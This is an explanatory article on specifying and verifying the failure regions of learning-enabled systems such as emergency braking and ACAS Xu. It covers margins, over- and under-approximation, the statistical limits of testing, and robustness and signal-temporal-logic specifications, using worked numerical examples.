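# Specifying and Verifying the Failure Regions of Learning-Enabled Safety-Critical Systems

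## What is a failure region, and what must be fixed before one can be verified?

A machine's failure region is the set of conditions under which it violates a stated safety requirement. An engineer can work out much of a crane's failure region from its design, such as the combinations of load and reach that would tip it over. This is harder for a learning-enabled system, in which at least one component, usually a neural network, learned its behaviour from data instead of being programmed. Nobody wrote down the rule that component follows, so an engineer cannot inspect the rule to find where it fails.

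A neural network is a mathematical function that passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Although the arithmetic is easy, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the resulting functions can be very complex and have effectively infinitely many possible inputs, so the inputs can't be checked one by one.

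Engineers nonetheless use these functions to control heavy, fast machines. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, list self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance among the uses. Another is automatic emergency braking, in which a car detects an obstacle ahead and brakes without waiting for the driver; the detector can be a neural network. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, reported in November 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that almost all new light vehicles have this technology, but that preliminary tests on 2025 models show it has trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency therefore proposed to give large carmakers until September 2031, two years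 longer than planned, to meet a stricter standard.

"High speed and low light" is only a rough description of a failure region because it gives no exact limits for speed or light. Formal methods, a branch of computer science, aim to supply such limits with proof. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020) describes the field as being, at root, about proof. Someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do, and an algorithm searches for a proof that the system meets it, as is routine in chip design.

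### Does system S in environment E satisfy specification φ?

Seshia and colleagues define the verification problem with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of the environment, E; and the property to verify, φ. The answer is yes or no, depending on whether S satisfies φ in E. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a specific run of the system that violates φ. Some tools also support a "yes" with a proof that others can check.

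For example, a car might be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 8 m/s every second, and φ requires it to stop before it reaches the obstacle. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400/16 = 25 m. If the detector is a neural network that may respond up to one second late, the car may travel another 20 m before it brakes and need 45 m in all. The car always hits the obstacle if it first comes into view less than 25 m away, however good the network, and never hits it if it comes into view more than 45 m away. Between those distances, the outcome depends on how quickly the network responds.

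A failure region is defined only for a specific S, E and φ, and changing any one of them can move its limits. Rain that halves the deceleration raises the limits from 25 m and 45 m to 50 m and 70 m, so a gap of 48 m goes from never failing to always failing with no change to the car. A stricter φ also raises them. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, consider a rule that the car must stay more than 5 m from whatever is ahead, which would make the limits 30 m and 50 m on the dry road. A better detector, never more than half a second late, would lower the original 45 m limit to 35 m.

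A current recall case has the same structure. Waymo's driverless cars had a defect that could lead them to pass stopped school buses with red lights flashing or stop arms extended, and the company issued a software update. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, by which time Waymo said every affected vehicle had the fix. The update changed only S, since the rule and the buses stayed the same, and it evidently did not change S enough to empty the failure region.

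The three inputs are harder to specify than they may seem. Even the full list of trained weights does not fully specify S, because a deployed network rounds at every step instead of computing with exact real numbers, and rounding makes the order of operations matter. In standard double-precision arithmetic, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to attack verifiers. They built networks that behave properly in exact arithmetic but switch to other behaviour when run on a machine whose arithmetic has particular features, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Rounding is unlikely to do this much damage unless someone designs the network to exploit it, but a proof about the weights alone still does not establish how the network will behave on a car's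 computer.

E is hard to specify because nobody can list everything in a city street that might matter, let alone how each pedestrian will behave. The 45 m in the braking example holds only under the unstated assumptions that the road is dry, the obstacle stands still and nothing else is in the lane.

φ is awkward for a different reason. A mathematical definition of a pedestrian, in terms of pixels, may be impossible to write, so there is no obvious specification for a pedestrian detector on its own. Seshia and colleagues recommend starting from the whole vehicle, where "keep a minimum distance" is easy to state, and working back to what the detector must deliver. Tran and Xiang draw the corresponding line between two kinds of verification. A specification for a network alone usually concerns its outputs; a specification for a machine under a network's control usually concerns physical states,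 such as position and speed.

### Pixels, states or weather

A failure region can therefore lie in quite different spaces, one of which is the space of network inputs. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Nearly all of them are random noise that no camera will ever record. A verifier may need a region defined in this space, but no one could tell from looking at it when to slow down.

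The space of physical states is far smaller. For the braking car, it contains only the gap and the speed. Environment parameters, such as light, rain or the speed of the traffic, form another small space, which is the one NHTSA's "high-speed and low-light" refers to. Speed belongs to both spaces because it is a state that changes during braking and also a condition under which the episode begins. To test a camera-based system in such a space, engineers need a renderer, a program that turns "dusk, 20 m/s, obstacle at 40 m" into an image. People can then understand the region's description, but they must trust the renderer.

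*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats a failure as a trajectory over time, because the system and its surroundings affect each other at every step. A single point in the space may therefore represent a sequence of disturbances, such as a gust followed two seconds later by a swerving cyclist, and the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with the number of steps.

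### The boundary as a zero level

A yes-or-no specification divides the space in two without showing how near any point is to the dividing line. For that one needs a margin, a number that is positive when the specification holds and negative when it fails. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, attach such a function to a network's outputs. Corso and colleagues describe one for requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, where a negative value also indicates how badly the system failed. For the braking car the margin is the distance left over:

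margin = gap − v²/16 − v × delay

with the gap in metres, the speed v in metres per second and the delay in seconds. The failure region is the set of points where the margin is negative, and the failure boundary is its zero level, the set where the margin is exactly zero. Whether zero itself counts as a pass is a convention; Boetius and colleagues say yes.

If the margin changes continuously, it passes through zero on every path from safe to unsafe conditions. But if a detector's delay jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 seconds as dusk falls, the margin jumps too, and the failure region can then have a boundary along which the margin is never zero.

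On a graph of the gap against speed, a delay of zero gives a lower curve and a delay of one second gives an upper one.

| Speed (m/s) | Gap needed, no delay (m) | Gap needed, 1 s delay (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 | 16.25 |
| 20 | 25 | 45 |
| 30 | 56.25 | 86.25 |
| 40 | 100 | 140 |

Both curves start at the origin. The lower one is almost flat at first and then steepens, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. The upper one climbs from the start. The width of the band between them in metres equals the car's speed in metres per second. At 10 m/s the band is wider than the braking distance, but at 40 m/s, just under the 90 mph at which the new US standard still requires the brakes to engage, it is less than half the braking distance. The true failure boundary for a particular network lies inside the band and need not be smooth, because the delay may vary with the light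 or the colour of the obstacle. At 20 m/s and a gap of 35 m, the car avoids a collision only if the network responds within half a second.

### Finding, proving, mapping, measuring

People who say they have "verified" such a system may have done any of four things. The least demanding is falsification, a search for one counterexample. It is often quick, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. A successful search can also mislead. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that these searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. For the braking car, a search might return "30 m/s, gap 50 m", a real crash that reveals nothing about the network because no detector could have prevented it.

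Proving that there is no failure means showing that the margin stays non-negative at every point of a chosen set. For a network on its own, Liu and colleagues write this as the implication that if the input lies in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. Whether the implication can be proved depends heavily on the choice of X. For the car above, "no collision" is provable only if X is restricted, for example to gaps above 45 m.

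A proof attempt that ends in one counterexample does not show how far the failures extend. Computing the whole failure region does. An exact computation would also complete the two previous tasks, because any point in the region is a counterexample and an empty region proves that none exists.

Measuring the probability of failure also requires E to include a distribution, which describes how often each condition occurs. A small region of the graph can account for much of that probability if most driving happens under those conditions. Boetius and colleagues compute lower and upper limits on such probabilities that hold with certainty, whereas sampling provides only confidence intervals. The general problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle for which finding even one may be difficult. A failure probability of zero does not prove that no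 failure exists, since an isolated failing point can have probability zero.

### Which way to err

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Neither property is much use alone. A program that returns "unknown" for every question is sound. Szász and colleagues observe that a plain search for counterexamples counts as complete if it returns "true" whenever it finds none, even though a failed search does not prove that the system is safe.

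Sound verifiers often return "unknown" because they approximate. An over-approximation is a computed set that contains the true set, and an under-approximation is a computed set contained in the true set. Suppose that the detector's delay in daylight never exceeds 0.4 seconds, but the verifier lacks the compute for an exact calculation and can only guarantee a limit of 0.6 seconds. At 20 m/s, it will correctly certify any gap above 37 m. For a gap of 35 m it will return "unknown", although the car would stop within 33 m. *FAME* (2026) calls this a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

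The safe direction of approximation therefore depends on the task. A proof requires an over-approximation of the failure region, because if the larger set is empty, the true one is too, and any condition outside it is safe. A list of real failures requires an under-approximation, so that every point inside it is a real failure. An over-approximation also gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, which is the limit needed for a safety argument, and an under-approximation gives a lower limit. Mapping the whole region requires both, and whether the conditions between them cause failure remains unknown. The directions are easy to confuse because they reverse for the *safe* set, where an over-approximation is dangerous since it can include conditions in which the car crashes.

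The same logic applies to E. A model that permits more behaviour than the real world can only enlarge the failure region, so safety proofs that use it also hold on the real road, but its counterexamples may not occur there. Seshia and colleagues warn that for autonomous machines, such permissive models can produce so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless in practice.

The points below the lower braking curve under-approximate the failure region, and those below the upper curve over-approximate it. Drawing the curves required no analysis of the network's weights. Dreossi and colleagues similarly bracket the failures of a simulated braking system, using one detector that is always right and one that is always wrong, and call what lies between a "region of uncertainty". Finding the failures within that region requires analyzing the network. The upper curve, though, is guaranteed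 to be an over-approximation only if the one-second limit holds, and that limit is itself a claim about the network that must be proved.

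## Why seek proofs when systems can be tested?

An engineer could check the one-second limit on the detector's delay by timing its responses to many test scenes. If every response comes within a second, more tests give more confidence in the limit. But confirming a failure rate as low as that expected of an airliner would take more tests than anyone could feasibly run.

### Three billion hours without a failure

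If each test is an independent trial with the same unknown probability p of failure, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this chance drops to 5% when p times n is about 3. If the detector passes all n tests, any p above 3/n would have made that result less than 5% likely, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. A thousand tests without a failure therefore rule out rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

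The formula also works for hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even if one critical system failed at only that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Showing this rate by testing takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines running continuously.

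Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a required failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. They found that testers would wait, on average, 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies, although budgets rarely allow more than ten.

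A Bayesian calculation, which updates a prior belief on the evidence, does not help much. Littlewood and Strigini show that for someone with no prior knowledge of a system's reliability, a thousand hours of operation without failure justify only even odds of another thousand without failure. A stronger claim requires a strong prior belief that the system is reliable, and something other than the test has to justify that belief.

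Testing is much better at measuring ordinary failure rates. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, which puts the true rate between about 1.0 and 1.6 if crashes are independent, so testing can settle the comparison without a proof. The fleet's record is much weaker evidence about a type of failure that has never happened. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's total had reached 271 million miles. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is 13.5 million hours, and the 95% upper limit on the rate of such a failure is still more than 200 times the airliner figure.

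### What a new version does to the count

Waymo changed its software during those 271 million miles, so they cover more than one system, but the 3/n formula requires p to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit. After a fix, testing alone can restore confidence only through another long run without failures. A fix may also fail to fully correct the problem, as Waymo's school-bus update did.

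Some engineers have instead tried to predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from how quickly it improves as they remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

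Neural networks make the problem worse. A programmer who repairs ordinary code can often show that the change affects only one function, but retraining can change every weight and so alter how the network responds to scenes it used to handle well. Yet retraining has to be routine, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies. A machine that works among the public will keep encountering unfamiliar objects, and its makers must collect data on them and retrain it. Testing must then start again from zero. A proof also stops applying when the weights change, but a verifier that took a day on the old network may well take a day on the new one.

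### What an average leaves out

The 3/n limit applies to the average failure rate over whatever mix of conditions the tests sampled. If the detector always misses a cyclist in front of a low sun, and one scene in 10,000 contains such a cyclist, a random sample of 10,000 scenes has a 37% chance of containing none. The detector's average accuracy would be 99.99%, but in a city where such scenes are a hundred times as common, it would fail on 1% of scenes.

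Learned components are prone to this kind of failure because engineers usually train them to minimize average error. The National Academies explain that such training sacrifices performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. They give the example of a medical-imaging system trained at a university hospital and then moved to a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans. A proof that covers a region holds at every point in it, including points that rarely occur.

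### The verified-AI programme

Seshia and colleagues have made the fullest case for seeking such proofs, in a 2016 white paper and revisions up to 2022. They define verified AI as the goal of designing AI systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" against mathematically specified requirements. They identify five challenges to achieving this and propose a principle for addressing each.

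They begin with the environment, since engineers often turn to learning because they cannot describe the surroundings in advance. They propose building E from data and probabilities, and doing so "introspectively", with an algorithm that works back from the system and φ to the weakest assumptions about E that would allow a proof. For the braking car, these might be a minimum grip and a minimum distance at which obstacles come into view. The car can then monitor the assumptions as it drives and slow down when one fails.

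Specification is the next challenge. Labelled training images are often the only statement of what a detector should do, and they give the right answer only for those images. Besides specifying the whole vehicle's behaviour first, Seshia and colleagues recommend combining yes-or-no rules with numerical ones and using "specification mining", in which an algorithm infers requirements from data or observed behaviour. However, requirements mined from a network's own behaviour may reproduce its mistakes.

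The network is also hard to model. Seshia and colleagues used detectors with up to 60 million parameters, which is modest today. Some systems also keep learning after the proof is finished. Seshia and colleagues propose abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler model that a verifier can analyze. They also want learning systems to provide explanations with their predictions, and analysts to vary meaningful features of a scene, such as the position of a car, instead of single pixels.

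Even once S, E and φ are specified, the proof still has to be computed. Chip designers have powerful general-purpose proof engines, but for AI systems the verification problem is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. The proposed approach is to measure quantities instead of requiring yes-or-no answers, generate training and test data at random under formal constraints, and divide the verification into smaller proofs. For example, one proof might show that the detector responds within a second, and another that the car stops in time if it does. An algorithm would have to derive the requirement that the detector must meet.

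Seshia and colleagues think the toughest challenge may be to build systems that are correct by construction. They propose pairing the learner with a program that searches for violations and feeds each counterexample back into training. They would also confine learning to a safety envelope computed beforehand, and add a verified backup that takes over when the learned component behaves incorrectly. They need the backup because they doubt that anyone can verify such systems without restrictive assumptions. The resulting proofs therefore have the form "if these assumptions hold, φ holds", and much of the argument against the programme concerns the assumptions.

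### Objections and replies

Littlewood and Strigini, who showed the limits of testing, also saw limits in proof. They object that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ. For the braking car, even a correct proof that no collision happens above 45 m gives no assurance on ice. Other engineers cover the gap between description and reality with a design margin, building for more load than they expect, but software has no clear equivalent of load. Proofs can also contain errors, and if a proof is wrong, the true failure rate could be anything.

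One reply is that testing also depends on a model. Test results carry over to real use only if the test cases are representative, and the National Academies note that some of the assumptions behind this cannot be checked before deployment, such as whether the unfamiliar objects used in testing resemble those the system will encounter later. Writing a proof at least requires stating its assumptions. This is a good argument against preferring simulation to proof, but a weaker one against testing on real roads, which have ice, glare and other conditions that nobody thought to include in E.

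The specification used in a proof may also be wrong or address the wrong problem. Many existing proofs about vision networks concern tiny changes to pixels, but the National Academies observe that other changes, such as those in the weather, often cannot be described so simply. Defenders of proof can answer that tests also need a specification to determine whether each run passed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but say that doubts then arise about the simulator and the "oracle" that judges the results. Even so, a human observer on a test drive, unlike a verifier, can recognize a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody had written a rule against.

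Engineers who shrink a network until a verifier can handle it could instead spend that time testing the network they intend to use. Bishop, a software-reliability researcher at City, University of London, argues that a system can be safer than software testing alone would show, because outside safeguards stop some failures from becoming accidents and engineers correct faults that appear in service. If safeguards catch 99 failures in 100, a target of one accident per billion hours allows one software failure per ten million hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 30 million hours without a failure, which a large fleet could accumulate.

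For learned components, both parts of this argument need care. Correcting a fault means retraining, which carries the risks already described. The figure of 99 in 100 must hold for the failures that actually occur, but Littlewood and Strigini report that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot establish that components fail independently at such low failure rates, for the same reason that they cannot establish the rates themselves.

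Evidence from proofs and tests can be combined. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating a proof as support for some probability that a system has no faults, rather than for a particular failure rate. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a proof and its assumptions hold, and testing shows that the failure rate is at most one per million hours even if they don't. The expected rate is then at most one per hundred million hours. To reach one per billion, the engineers would have to be 99.9% sure. That figure seems hard to justify because, as Littlewood and Strigini complain, nobody collects evidence on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

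### Two reviews from 2025

The National Academies conclude that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks and that verification therefore has to rely on testing. By their account, verification methods were "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models at the end of 2024. They consider it infeasible to scale those methods to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the very large general-purpose networks that include language models. They are almost as dissatisfied with testing. Researchers mostly measure the accuracy of single models, and the National Academies describe methods for evaluating a whole system in its intended setting as largely undeveloped.

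The best image classifier cited by the National Academies committee gets 97.0% of a standard benchmark right, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher, though the comparison is loose because mislabelling a photograph is not equivalent to causing a crash. The committee sees no way for machine learning alone to close this gap. It looks to the design of the whole system, for example radar that still works when the camera fails. It also wants learned components redesigned to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the conditions they are meant for, which an average over test data cannot establish.

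*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania, compares several methods of assurance without favoring any one. It finds that worst-case proofs give the strongest assurance but are hard to obtain for large systems. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible and better suited to an uncertain environment, but they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice. Testing remains crucial, although it offers no formal guarantee and still lacks good measures of how much a set of tests has covered. Monitoring a system in operation also helps, but a car on the road has no ground truth to compare its detections with.

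The workshop's participants also worried that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make systems overcautious and therefore less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow satisfies a rule against hitting whatever is ahead, but it is more likely to be hit from behind.

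## How is a failure written in formal terms?

The car that brakes for every shadow passes verification because the specification φ has no rule against needless braking, so the wording of φ matters as much as the proof. Researchers use several kinds of formula, which differ in whether a failure is a single input, a pair of inputs, a whole drive or a rate over many drives.

### Inputs and outputs of one network

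The simplest kind joins a precondition P on a network's input x to a postcondition Q on its output f(x):

for every x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x))

The arrow means "implies". The failure region is the set of inputs that satisfy P but whose outputs break Q.

The best-known examples concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn away from an intruder. Its developers precomputed the best advice for each situation, but the resulting table took up more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Neural networks could reproduce the table in under 3 MB. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance ρ and angle θ to the intruder, the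 intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property φ3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

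if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, so a ψ near π means the headings are almost opposite. A suitable margin is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four scores. Katz and colleagues proved φ3 for all 42 networks they checked it on. They also refuted φ8, which limits the advisories allowed after a "weak left" when the vertical separation is large. The counterexample was an input on which a network disagreed with the original table.

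Random testing would be a poor way to check φ3. The inputs that φ3 covers fill about one part in 40 million of the volume of the operating ranges given in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), so a sample of 1.5 million random inputs would probably include none of them.

But φ3 gives little assurance about collisions. Bak and Tran point out that it is an "open-loop" property, which constrains a single execution of a network, whereas avoiding a collision depends on how the aircraft responds to a series of advisories. In φ3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in under a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Bak and Tran count any pass within 500 feet at the same altitude as a near collision, so if the two aircraft are already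 at the same altitude, the turn that φ3 guarantees comes too late to prevent one.

### Small changes to one input

Engineers can write P for ACAS Xu in feet and radians because its inputs have a physical meaning. Single pixels don't, so most specifications for image networks start from an example instead. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if:

for every x′: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ ⇒ f gives x′ the same label as x

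The expression ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change to any one number in the input. With δ = 1/255, each colour value in an image may change by at most one step out of 255. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists this limit among the tasks in an annual contest between verifiers.

The suitable δ varies between inputs. Katz and colleagues checked one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 altered the advisory, but at another, the largest δ that left the advisory unchanged was between 0.025 and 0.05.

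Local robustness does not require the label to be right, so a detector that misses a cyclist in one photograph and in every near copy of it is still locally robust there. A proof for a million photographs also does not cover an image that differs from all of them by more than δ, and dusk changes most pixels by far more than one step. Seshia, Desai and colleagues propose "semantic robustness" in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. It requires similar outputs for similar *scenes* and uses a renderer to turn each scene into an image. This covers changes such as dusk much better, if the renderer is accurate.

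No useful classifier can be locally robust at every possible input, because its label has to change somewhere, and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. Katz and colleagues therefore call a network globally robust if, whenever two inputs differ by at most δ, each of the network's scores differs by at most ε. Checking this requires two copies of the network side by side, and they managed it only for small networks.

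### Comparing two runs

Global robustness is a relational property, which compares two runs or two networks. Another is monotonicity:

for every x₁, x₂: x₁ ≤ x₂ ⇒ f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)

A loan-scoring system may be required to meet this rule: if two applicants differ only in income, the one who earns more should not get a lower score. A counterexample is a pair of applications, so the failure region lies in a space with twice as many dimensions as the space of single applications. An engineer also cannot say which of the two scores is wrong.

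Until 2026, VNN-LIB, the standard format for giving such problems to verifiers, allowed only one network with one input and one output. Engineers got around this by merging several copies into one larger network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that this meant the file engineers verified was not the file they deployed. In the new version, a query can declare a network f and a second network marked "equal-to f", each with its own inputs. It can then assert that the first applicant earns more than the second, is otherwise identical and gets a lower score. If no values make all these assertions true, the network is monotonic in income. The query describes the failure region, and the verifier proves the property by showing that this region is empty.

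The marker "isomorphic-to" declares a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a retrained version. This could reduce the need to restart testing after retraining. If a verifier proves that the old and new networks agree throughout a region, evidence about the old network's behaviour there also applies to the new one. Roy and colleagues also let a query specify the number format. Declaring the numbers as "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding, at the risk of a false proof.

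VNN-LIB 2.0 has spread quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in that format. The competition's monotonicity tasks include some on networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last.

### Requirements over time

A failure of a whole car shows up in a trace, a record of how quantities such as distance change during a run. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on traces. STL formulas start from predicates of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ turns the state x into a number (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*). Engineers combine predicates with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "until" (U), and attach a time interval I to "until". Two useful abbreviations are G for "always" and F for "eventually". A trace either satisfies or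 violates a formula, and does so by some margin.

| Formula | True when | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ is at least zero now | The value of μ |
| ¬φ | φ is false | Minus the margin of φ |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | Both are true | The smaller of the two margins |
| G_I φ | φ is true at every time in I | The smallest margin of φ over I |
| F_I φ | φ is true at some time in I | The largest margin of φ over I |
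| φ₁ U_I φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some time in I, and φ₁ is true until then | For each time in I, take the smaller of φ₂'s margin then and φ₁'s smallest margin up to then; the largest result is the margin |

Fainekos and Pappas had proposed graded values of this kind for a related logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. The usual reference for STL is Donzé and Maler (2010), *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*.

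The requirement "distance is always at least 5 m" becomes G(d − 5 ≥ 0). Suppose that the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s and its detector responds after half a second. The car covers 10 m before it brakes and 25 m while braking, and stops after three seconds. Here are two runs, one with an initial gap of 41 m and the other with 38 m:

| Time (s) | d in run A (m) | d − 5 | d in run B (m) | d − 5 |
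|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 36 | 38 | 33 |
| 1 | 22 | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Since G takes the smallest value, run A has a margin of 1 and run B has a margin of −2. Run B violates the requirement by 2 m, although the car hits nothing.

To get from traces to a failure boundary, treat the margin as a function of the conditions that produced the trace. For this car it is the earlier braking margin less the required 5 m:

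margin = gap − v²/16 − v × delay − 5

At 20 m/s with a half-second delay, the boundary lies at a gap of 40 m, between the two runs. For most systems nobody has such a formula for the boundary, so a simulator has to compute the margin one point at a time. Dreossi and colleagues call the set of inputs that satisfy an STL formula its validity domain, and note that simulation tools can approximate it by sampling. The margin helps locate the boundary because interpolating between 1 at 41 m and −2 at 38 m gives an estimate of 40 m, whereas a "pass" and a "fail" would show only that the boundary lies somewhere between those gaps.

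The margin also shows how large measurement errors can be without changing the verdict. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that a small change in a trace changes the margin by a bounded amount. In run A, the requirement still holds if every distance is wrong by up to 1 m. The margin can still change sharply when dusk suddenly slows the detector, because the trace then changes a lot.

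The margin is a crude measure of danger because it records only the worst moment. A car that comes within 3 m for an instant scores the same as one that follows at 3 m for an hour. Combining "at least 5 m" with "at most 20 m/s" means taking the smaller of a distance and a speed, so switching to kilometres per hour could change which is smaller. It cannot change the sign, so the failure region stays the same. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several definitions of the margin, each with different properties. Under the usual definition, when a formula has a margin of exactly zero, its negation does too. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats that result as inconclusive.

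### Requirements with probabilities

G(d − 5 ≥ 0) allows no exceptions, and a car that relies on a camera will probably have some. A probabilistic requirement sets a limit on how often they may occur:

P[G(d − 5 ≥ 0)] ≥ 0.9999

The probability of failure over a whole run can be much higher than the probability at each moment. If a three-second run contains 30 checks, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failure, about 3% of runs contain at least one failure. Tumova and colleagues describe a variant of STL that limits the risk on individual predicates.

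The failure boundary also depends on the required probability. Suppose the detector responds within 0.5 seconds in 99.9% of encounters and within 0.7 seconds in 99.99%. At 20 m/s, a gap of 40 m is enough for a 99.9% requirement, but a 99.99% requirement needs 44 m. A single run that ends 3 m from an obstacle does not refute either requirement, because both limit how often such runs occur.

### What is a pedestrian in pixels?

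All the formulas for the braking car use the distance to an obstacle, but a camera provides only pixels. In his slides for a 2021 talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia asks, "How do you specify 'a car'?" The same pedestrian produces very different pixel values at noon and at night in a raincoat, while a poster of a pedestrian on the side of a bus can produce nearly the same values as a real one. If engineers could write a rule that sorted such images correctly, they could program it instead of training a network.

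The object-detection task that Ladner and colleagues describe avoids the question by requiring the network to keep detecting the same object in a given image when the pixels change slightly. This is local robustness again, and it relies on someone having labelled the original image.

In STL, the whole-vehicle requirement that Seshia and colleagues would start from is:

G(the car is moving ⇒ distance to any obstacle > Δ)

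This formula contains no terms for pixels or the network. The condition "is moving" exempts a stopped car that a pedestrian walks up to. Engineers can use the formula to derive a deadline for the detector. With Δ = 5 m, it has to respond in less than (gap − 5 − v²/16)/v seconds. At 20 m/s, that is 1.5 seconds for a gap of 60 m and 0.5 seconds for 40 m. The calculation shows which errors matter. Seshia gives two examples of misclassified images from a braking simulation, one harmless and one hazardous.

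The derived requirement still refers to an obstacle, so checking that a network responds within half a second to an obstacle 40 m away requires determining which images show one at that distance. The environment model E, rather than φ, must now address this problem by describing how scenes become images. Seshia and colleagues say that the constraints they derive show where to search for counterexamples but are not a specification of the network.

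A car that never moves also satisfies the formula, so engineers need a second requirement, such as that the car eventually arrives. They derive a limit on the detector's false alarms from that requirement. Both limits hold only for one vehicle; worn brakes, for example, shorten the deadline.

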